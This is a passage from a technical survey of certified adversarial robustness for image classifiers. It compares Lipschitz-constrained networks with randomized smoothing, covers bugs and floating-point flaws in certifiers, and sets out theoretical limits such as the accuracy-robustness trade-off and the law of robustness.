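Rescaling a trained network does not change its certified radii, but the choice of Lipschitz constant L before training does, because cross-entropy depends on the absolute size of the margins. Certification at a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2 for L = 1 and about 26 for L = 128. In a two-class problem, a margin of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 55%, so increasing the margin further still reduces the loss substantially. A margin of 26 corresponds to near certainty, and the loss is already close to zero at much smaller margins.

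In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with different Lipschitz constants on CIFAR-10. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Constant | No attack | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Under AutoAttack, ε = 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 23.0% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 13.5% |
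| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 3.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 1.6% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 5.5% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% | 1.2% |

Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) sets the network's Lipschitz constant L automatically. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on held-out images and divides L by T. This shrinks L if the network is overconfident (T above 1) and raises it if the network is underconfident. Starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same final value, about 35.

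Calibration is a sensible way to avoid searching over L, but it does not select the most robust network. Without an offset, LiST certified about half as many images as the network with L = 4. Chiron and colleagues report 25.8% instead of 34.5% in a separate comparison, so the true figure may be even lower. With an offset of 3, LiST's clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower than that of the L = 4 network, but its certified accuracy was 0.9 points higher and its confidence was far more reliable.

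The table also shows how much certificates can underestimate robustness. At L = 128, fewer than 1% of the images were certified at a distance of 0.14, yet the network still classified 32.8% correctly under AutoAttack at 0.5. A stronger attack might lower that number, but most of the gap is probably due to the loose bound.

### What the budgets mean

A budget of 36/255, or 0.141, lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The attacker could instead change 36², or 1,296, values by one step each. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 0.0025, or two thirds of a step. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by less than a tenth of a step. A person would not notice such changes.

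A certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers only a small part of the perturbations that adversarial training is meant to protect against. The standard ℓ2 budget for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is 3.5 times as large. The standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which is 12 times as large.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table shows results from Hu and colleagues for their network, LipNeXt, and for earlier networks, all trained without artificially generated images. The networks labelled "Cayley" and "AOL" are built from the layers of those names.

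| Images | Network | Weights (millions) | No attack | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| | AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| | BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
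| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

At about the same size and clean accuracy, LipNeXt improved on BRONet's certified accuracy mainly at the larger perturbation budgets. AOL still had the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, but it misclassified many more clean images. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size on CIFAR-10 raised its certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255. Hu and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they scaled up further, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. They reduced it by training with generated images.

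ImageNet had long been the weak point of these methods. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two budgets, 36/255 and 1.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | No attack | Certified, 36/255 | No attack | Certified, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
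| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The clearest advance is at ε = 1, where LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 8 points higher than LiResNet's and its clean accuracy was more than twice as high. At ε = 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt beat BRONet by 3.6 points. The lead was only 0.5 points when BRONet was trained with generated images, even though LipNeXt had 23 times as many parameters.

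Certified accuracy kept improving as networks grew, though width helped more than depth. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, with 32 layers and a budget of ε = 1, doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling it again raised it to 30.0%. Each doubling quadrupled the number of weights. Going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers brought no further gain. With the number of weights fixed at one billion, 32 layers worked best. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion weights added 0.9 points at ε = 36/255 and 1.3 points at ε = 1. At this rate, it would take many more doublings in size to certify most photographs.

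The strongest LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, with 512 million weights and generated training images, reached 92.7% accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy of 81.7% at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The leading network on RobustBench kept 87.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, which is slightly larger than 108/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is guaranteed, while the RobustBench figure was measured only against known attacks, but the gap of more than 30 points is large enough to matter when choosing between them.

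### Segmentation and text

The same certificate works for tasks other than labelling whole images, such as segmentation, where a network assigns a class like "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. A single perturbation of length ε cannot necessarily flip every pixel whose certified radius is below ε, because all pixels share one limit on the total change in the scores. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) use this limit in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* to bound how many pixels can flip. A perturbation can flip several pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². If a thousand pixels each have a radius of 0.02, a perturbation of length 0.1 can flip at most 25 of them, because 0.1²/0.02² = 25. When the radii differ, one adds up their squares, starting with the smallest, until the next would take the total above ε².

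On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the Lipschitz-constrained network certified 81.8% of pixels as correct at ε = 0.1 and 77.3% at ε = 0.17, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. A method based on random noise, the subject of the next section, reached 83.1% and 84.8% but took about a minute per image.

However, this budget is tiny for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each image has about 3.1 million colour values, and a perturbation of length 0.1 can change at most 650 of them by one 8-bit step. Even at this budget, the guarantee for finding polyps in endoscopy images was weak. It ensured only that an attacker could not make the network miss more than 61% of the polyp pixels. The real damage might be much smaller, because the calculation includes changes in the scores that no perturbation can produce.

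Certificates for text need a different distance from those for images, because text has no pixel values that can be shifted slightly. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that extends the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Bounding each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to such a distance gives a certified radius, measured in edits, after one pass through the network. A radius of 1.7, for example, would guarantee that no single edit changes the label, but would not guarantee this for two edits.

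### Why certificates can be wrong

A certificate is a theorem about exact numbers, but the program that calculates it can introduce errors. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found errors that an attacker could exploit in the program that Leino and colleagues had published.

In one demonstration, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary, non-robust network on handwritten digits. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. A bug in how the certification program handled small weights made it compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The program reported that the network was correct and certifiably robust on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 1.58, but they found adversarial examples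 within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. A second bug made the program certify any input whose scores were all equal, for every ε, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary.

Even with correct code, the radius could have been too large, because the power method underestimates singular values when it stops early. An underestimate of 1% in each of 50 layers would inflate the radius by 65%.

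Gram iteration avoids this by repeatedly replacing the matrix M with MᵀM. Each replacement squares the singular values, so the largest grows relative to the others. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never below its largest singular value, so computing it for the final matrix and taking the appropriate root gives an upper bound on the largest singular value of the original matrix. For the matrix diag(2, 1), whose largest singular value is 2, the two methods compare as follows when the power method starts from (1, 1).

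| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Tobler and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code, to write a certifier based on Gram iteration. For a digit classifier trained with the GloRo method of Leino and colleagues, it certified 95.74% of the test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. Users therefore lose little by switching to the verified program, and the unverified program's errors matter mainly when someone else supplies the network or the inputs.

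Tobler and colleagues' certifier calculates with exact fractions, but the network it certifies runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as run has no Lipschitz constant. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates caused by this rounding. In the three image classifiers used to test the certifier, Murray found them at distances of about 0.000002 or less. A search around ordinary test images found none at the usual perturbation budgets.

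Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the final layer to subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes essentially cancel and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But the common 32-bit format rounds numbers near a million to multiples of 1/16, and these rounding errors hide small differences between scores. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 test images at ε = 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that distance for 24 of them. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

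Murray's remedy subtracts from the margin a bound on the rounding error at every input within the budget. For the digit classifier, this lowered certified accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.2%. For the CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.141, it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, though measuring the rounding error with a more precise run of the network raised it to 27.5%. The check did not reduce certified accuracy when the networks ran in 64-bit arithmetic, but it certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, whose training relies on reduced precision. Its training uses a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than the one Murray tested, so if the finished network also ran in that format, its certificates would probably fail a check of this kind.

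## Does averaging over random noise make a classifier stable?

The networks in the previous two sections have a known Lipschitz constant because their designers restrict every layer. Randomised smoothing also gives a known constant, but without restricting the layers. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, uses an ordinary network to label each copy, and returns the most common label.

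The idea behind it is a classical treatment for rough functions. Convolving a function with a Gaussian replaces each value with a weighted average over the surrounding points, which flattens any feature much narrower than the Gaussian. Let f be the ordinary network, called the base classifier, and let e be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The vote share of class c is

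p_c(x) = probability that f(x + e) = c.

The function p_c is the convolution of a Gaussian with the function that is 1 where f outputs c and 0 elsewhere. It is therefore smooth, however jagged the decision regions of f are.

Averaging over noise stabilises the classifier from the section on ill-posed learning, whose score had a thousand narrow dips. The original classifier was right on 99.9995% of inputs between 0 and 1, but a change of 0.0005 was enough to flip any label. With σ = 0.01, the noisy copies of an input well inside the interval spread over dozens of dips, so the wrong label gets only about 0.0005% of the votes. By the formula derived below, no change smaller than 0.044 can then alter the result of the vote.

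Smoothing differs from adding noise only during training, the approximate gradient penalty described earlier, because the noise remains part of the finished classifier.

### From vote shares to a certified radius

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2.33) = 0.99, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The key lemma is that for any base classifier,

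Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the ℓ2 norm.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter credit this form of the result to two later papers.

If an attacker moves the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the points furthest in the direction of δ become more likely. The top class therefore loses the most votes when all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For an input at distance d from such a boundary, the vote share is Φ(d/σ), so Φ⁻¹ of the vote share is d/σ, which falls at a rate of exactly 1/σ as the input approaches the boundary. No other base classifier with the same vote share can lose votes faster, so this rate is the limit.

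Now let A be the top class and B the runner-up. A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount, so A stays ahead as long as

‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the right-hand side simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Using the vote share directly, without Φ⁻¹, would certify a radius of only about 0.61, because the share can change at a rate of up to 0.4/σ and could therefore fall from 0.99 to 0.5 over that distance.

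Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Two earlier papers had certified smoothed classifiers with looser formulas. The first, by Lécuyer and colleagues, used tools from differential privacy and certified 16% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their certification procedure has four steps:

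1. Label 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies because reusing the first sample would overestimate the vote share of a class that led by chance. The procedure also counts all votes for other classes as votes for a single competing class, which can only make the radius smaller.

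Estimating the agreement rate from a finite sample of noisy copies reduces the certified radius. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.99, whereas it would be 1.16 if the true rate were known to be 99%. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is within 0.02 of that exact value.

Sampling also limits the vote share that can be proven, even when all n noisy copies get the same label. If the true share were α^(1/n), all n copies would still agree with probability α, so a unanimous vote cannot prove a larger share at confidence 1 − α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993.

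| Copies, all with the same label | Largest radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

Taking more samples increases the certified radius only slightly, so a large radius requires a large σ. At σ = 0.25, for example, sampling 100,000 noisy copies of an image cannot certify a radius beyond 0.95.

A prediction without a certificate takes far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for each ImageNet prediction and reached 65% accuracy. The classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image to a point inside the certified radius where the vote is nearly tied, which will often make the classifier abstain but will rarely make it return a wrong label.

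### Making the base classifier tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are useless if the classifier cannot label noisy images reliably. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius in the example above is 1.16. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, show that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base network has not been trained on such noisy images.

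Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on images with the same level of noise used in the averaging. The network then has to handle typical perturbations rather than the worst one, which ordinary training teaches it to do well.

Hadi Salman and colleagues improved on this with SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training. SmoothAdv searches for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier rather than the base network, then trains the base network on them (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*). This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5.

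Both methods require training a network specially for smoothing. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by placing a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of a classifier already trained on clean images. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together form another base classifier. But the first denoisers were too weak, and this approach certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

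In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. The model takes as input a noisy image of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a depends on the noise level. Multiplying a noisy copy x + e from smoothing by √a gives noise of standard deviation σ√a, which matches the model's input if σ² = (1 − a)/a. For σ = 1 on the model's pixel scale, a is one half.

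A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which takes far less computation and made the classifier more accurate. They suggest that the first step already has all the available information about the image. Each further step adds a little fresh noise, so it can only lose information, and the model fills the gaps with guesses. With a large pretrained classifier and no further training, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

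Even a single denoising step can produce false details, much as learned MRI reconstruction does. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify images with such details and excludes them when fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead adjust the random noise by gradient ascent until the denoised image misleads the classifier as much as possible, then train the classifier on that image.

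Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) remove the separate denoiser in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They first train one network, rRCM, to give an image nearly the same representation at neighbouring noise levels, and to give different images different representations. They then fine-tune it to predict labels at a chosen noise level σ, so classifying each noisy copy takes only one pass through one network.

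### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table shows the share of ImageNet images that each method classified correctly with a certificate at each radius. Each value uses the noise level that worked best at that radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56% | 43% | 27% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no further training (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
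| rRCM (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, adversarial fine-tuning (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so the sampling error is 4 to 5 points. In their comparison, fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images gave 68% and 59% at the two smaller radii, so the gain from the adversarial version is about as large as the sampling error.

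Lei and colleagues report that rRCM beats the method of Carlini and colleagues by 5.3 points on average, but they compared it with their own rerun of that method, which used a weaker classifier. rRCM does worse than the original figures at radii of 0.5 and 1, and better at 2. Its clearer advantage is speed. rRCM took 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an image with 100,000 copies, while the rerun took 3 minutes 52 seconds with 10,000.

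### Choosing the noise level

The standard deviation σ of the noise has much the same role as λ in Tikhonov's method. A larger σ lowers the Lipschitz constant but also blurs differences that separate the classes. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

The best σ varies from image to image, so using a single value sacrifices some robustness. But if σ depends on the input, an attacker might change it by perturbing the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant within the certified radius. To guarantee this, they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list. This choice has its own certified radius, and the final label is certified within the smaller of the two radii.

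On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy at radii between 0.5 and 1 by a relative 16% to 20% over earlier methods with input-dependent noise. Prediction took about 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing.

### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 images in the usual test set at this speed would take more than 1,500 processor-hours. Most researchers therefore certify 1,000 images or fewer.

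Park and colleagues train a second network, a surrogate, to predict the vote share from the clean image in one pass. They measure how far the surrogate overstates the true share on a separate set of images, then lower its later predictions by enough to cover nearly all of those errors. The resulting certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary sampling. The method saves computation overall after about 100,000 predictions.

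The guarantee does not cover images that an attacker has perturbed, because it holds with high probability only for images drawn from the same source as the calibration images. The certificate also applies only to the vote, so the surrogate could mislabel a perturbed image even if the vote would not have changed.

Lin and colleagues avoid repeated passes in another way. They approximate the network near the image with a linear function and calculate how noise spreads through that function. This ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices. But the linear approximation assumes small noise, and the noise used in smoothing is large, so the calculated vote share could differ from the true one.

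### A small chance of error

Any certificate computed by sampling can be wrong with probability up to α. At α = 0.001, about 50 false certificates among 50,000 images would be within the allowed error rate. Hu and colleagues argue that this rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering the error rate would require many more noisy copies of each image.

The second part of this argument is weak. For a unanimous vote, the number of copies needed for a given radius is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing the error rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies. The probability of error never reaches zero, but it can easily fall below that of other failures, such as the rounding errors that can invalidate the certificates of Lipschitz-constrained networks.

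### Perturbations that change every pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise is much less suited to ℓ∞ attacks. Cohen and colleagues prove that the set of perturbations it can certify from the vote shares is exactly an ℓ2 ball. If an attacker changes all n values of an image by t, the perturbation has ℓ2 length t√n, so a radius R protects only against ℓ∞ changes up to R/√n. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1.16 allows each value to change by 0.003, about three quarters of one step in an 8-bit image.

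The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, 4/255, corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 1.6 even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, and accuracy had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1. A budget of 8/255 would require a σ of 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. Researchers have since proved similar limits for broad families of other noise distributions.

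As a partial answer, Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate stronger noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels divides the noise's standard deviation by 4. An image with four times as many pixels per side could then withstand four times the σ, and R would grow as fast as √n. This works only if the classifier doesn't need the fine detail that averaging removes.

### Comparison with Lipschitz-constrained networks

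At the same ℓ2 radius, smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than the best Lipschitz-constrained network, LipNeXt. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images with two billion weights, whereas Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% in 2019 by smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% with smoothing, but they used models pretrained on additional data.

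LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% at the larger radius of 0.5. A certificate at one radius also covers every smaller one, so their certified accuracy at 0.141 is at least 29.9 points higher than LipNeXt's.

On CIFAR-10 the methods are closer. LipNeXt, trained with generated images, certified 55.8% of test images at a radius of 108/255 (0.424). Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. At 36/255 (0.141), LipNeXt certified 81.7%. Smoothing certified 79.3% at 0.25 and therefore at least 79.3% at 0.141, so either method could be better at that radius.

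Smoothing probably does better because its Lipschitz constant comes from the averaging, so the base network can be as steep as the task requires. A Lipschitz-constrained network has to separate the classes while every layer is restricted. However, LipNeXt certifies an input in a single pass, while smoothing needs 10,000 to 100,000. Brau and colleagues regard this computation and the probabilistic guarantee as a strong obstacle to using smoothing in practice. A system that has to certify each camera image as it arrives could use LipNeXt, but smoothing would take a minute or more per image, which is likely too slow.

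## What does stability cost in accuracy, model size and data?

Nearly every method described so far made classifiers more stable but less accurate on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, *VanillaBench* found robust networks 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same architecture. Tikhonov's method involves a similar trade-off, because it shrinks the signal along with the noise. For classifiers, though, a better training objective, a larger network or more training images might avoid the loss.

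### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs follows a normal distribution with a small mean ηy and a standard deviation of 1. Each of these inputs alone is almost useless for predicting y, but their average has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. With η = 3/√d, the sign of this average gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

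An attacker who can change each input number by up to 2η (an ℓ∞ limit) can shift the mean of every weak number from ηy to −ηy, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. For d = 3,072, 2η is about 0.11. Reversing the sign of x₁ takes a change of more than 1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. On 5% of inputs, x₁ is wrong and the weak numbers point to the true class. A classifier that is 99% accurate can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so it usually has to follow the weak numbers when they disagree with x₁. The attack creates the same disagreement on the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, or 19% of all inputs. On the other 5%, x₁ and the attacked weak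 numbers both point to the wrong class.

More data cannot remove this conflict, because it lies in the distribution itself. On real images, however, adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images when there were few training images, most clearly for handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were more. This would be expected if adversarial training suppresses accidental patterns when the sample is small, and fragile but informative patterns when it is larger.

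### Are real classes far enough apart?

Tsipras and colleagues assume in their task that the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) object in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in common image datasets do not overlap. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes.

| Images | Between a test and a training image | Between two training images | Usual budget ε |
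|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, all these distances exceed 2ε, so an attacker who can change each image by at most ε cannot make two images of different classes identical.

Yang and colleagues prove that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands any perturbation smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. A picture of a dog is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least 2r from the lorries. Moving the picture by less than r leaves it less than r from the dogs and more than r from the lorries. Dividing the distances by r gives scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

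This refutes the idea that the conflict is inevitable for any task, but it does little to help find the classifier. The construction requires knowing every possible picture of a dog, not just a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they also measured separation on samples. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 is also weak separation, since only one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has to differ by that much.

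Their experiments suggest that at least part of the lost accuracy comes from poor generalisation. An adversarially trained network kept about 93% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% on test images. They also added dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the scores under attack. This cut the gap between training and test robustness from 42.7 to 26.5 points. Robust test accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and clean accuracy did not fall.

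### How the loss sets the trade-off

A low Lipschitz constant does not by itself limit accuracy, because scaling down a network's scores lowers the constant without changing the predicted labels. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that if two classes form closed sets, some 1-Lipschitz function separates them exactly, however complex the boundary. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. These results show what such networks can represent, but not how well they classify new images.

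Without a Lipschitz limit, cross-entropy has no best solution. For example, if the inputs −1 and +1 are labelled −1 and +1 and the score is wx, the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows but never reaches zero. Béthune and colleagues prove that a network's Lipschitz constant goes to infinity whenever training drives the cross-entropy towards zero. The problem fails Hadamard's first condition, that a solution exists, and a Lipschitz limit fixes this. The lack of a best solution helps to explain why ordinary networks have such large Lipschitz constants, but not why they have adversarial examples, since raising w does not move the decision boundary.

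With the limit in place, the temperature in the loss controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and large certified radii. Béthune and colleagues show that training at very high temperatures maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius of a misclassified image as negative.

That average can favour a less accurate classifier. Suppose 60% of dogs are at position 0 on a line and 40% at position 2, while 40% of lorries are at position 1 and 60% at position 3. Boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 classify everything correctly, with a radius of 0.5 at every position. The score 0.5 − x has a higher average of 0.7, because the lorries at 3 are 2.5 away from its boundary, but it misclassifies the dogs at 2 and is only 80% accurate.

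Béthune and colleagues adjusted the loss of a small 1-Lipschitz network and reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy at that radius. The architecture can do well on either measure, but no setting they tried did well on both.

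### The law of robustness

Solving n equations usually takes about n unknowns, so one might expect a network with n parameters to be able to fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes far more. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

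√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A constant that does not grow with n or d therefore requires about nd parameters.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The labels contain random noise, and the model's mean squared training error is clearly below the variance of that noise, so the model has fitted some of the noise.
- The model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, whose size has a polynomial limit in n and d.
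- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. With inputs scaled to a length of about 1, the probability that an L-Lipschitz function differs from its average by more than t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. A mixture of such distributions is also allowed.

The proof starts with random labels of ±1 and a single L-Lipschitz function chosen before anyone sees the data. By isoperimetry, the function is nearly constant on most inputs, so it takes at least one of the values +1 and −1 with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). With N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large, which is still tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters behaves like a finite collection with log N of about p, because each parameter can be rounded to a fine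 grid. Fitting the labels therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 dimensions each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with p = 1.5 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 10. Many robust networks have more than nd parameters, but this comparison is rough because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and photographs do not fill all 3,072 dimensions. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 has an effective dimension of about 28, which would reduce nd to 1.4 million.

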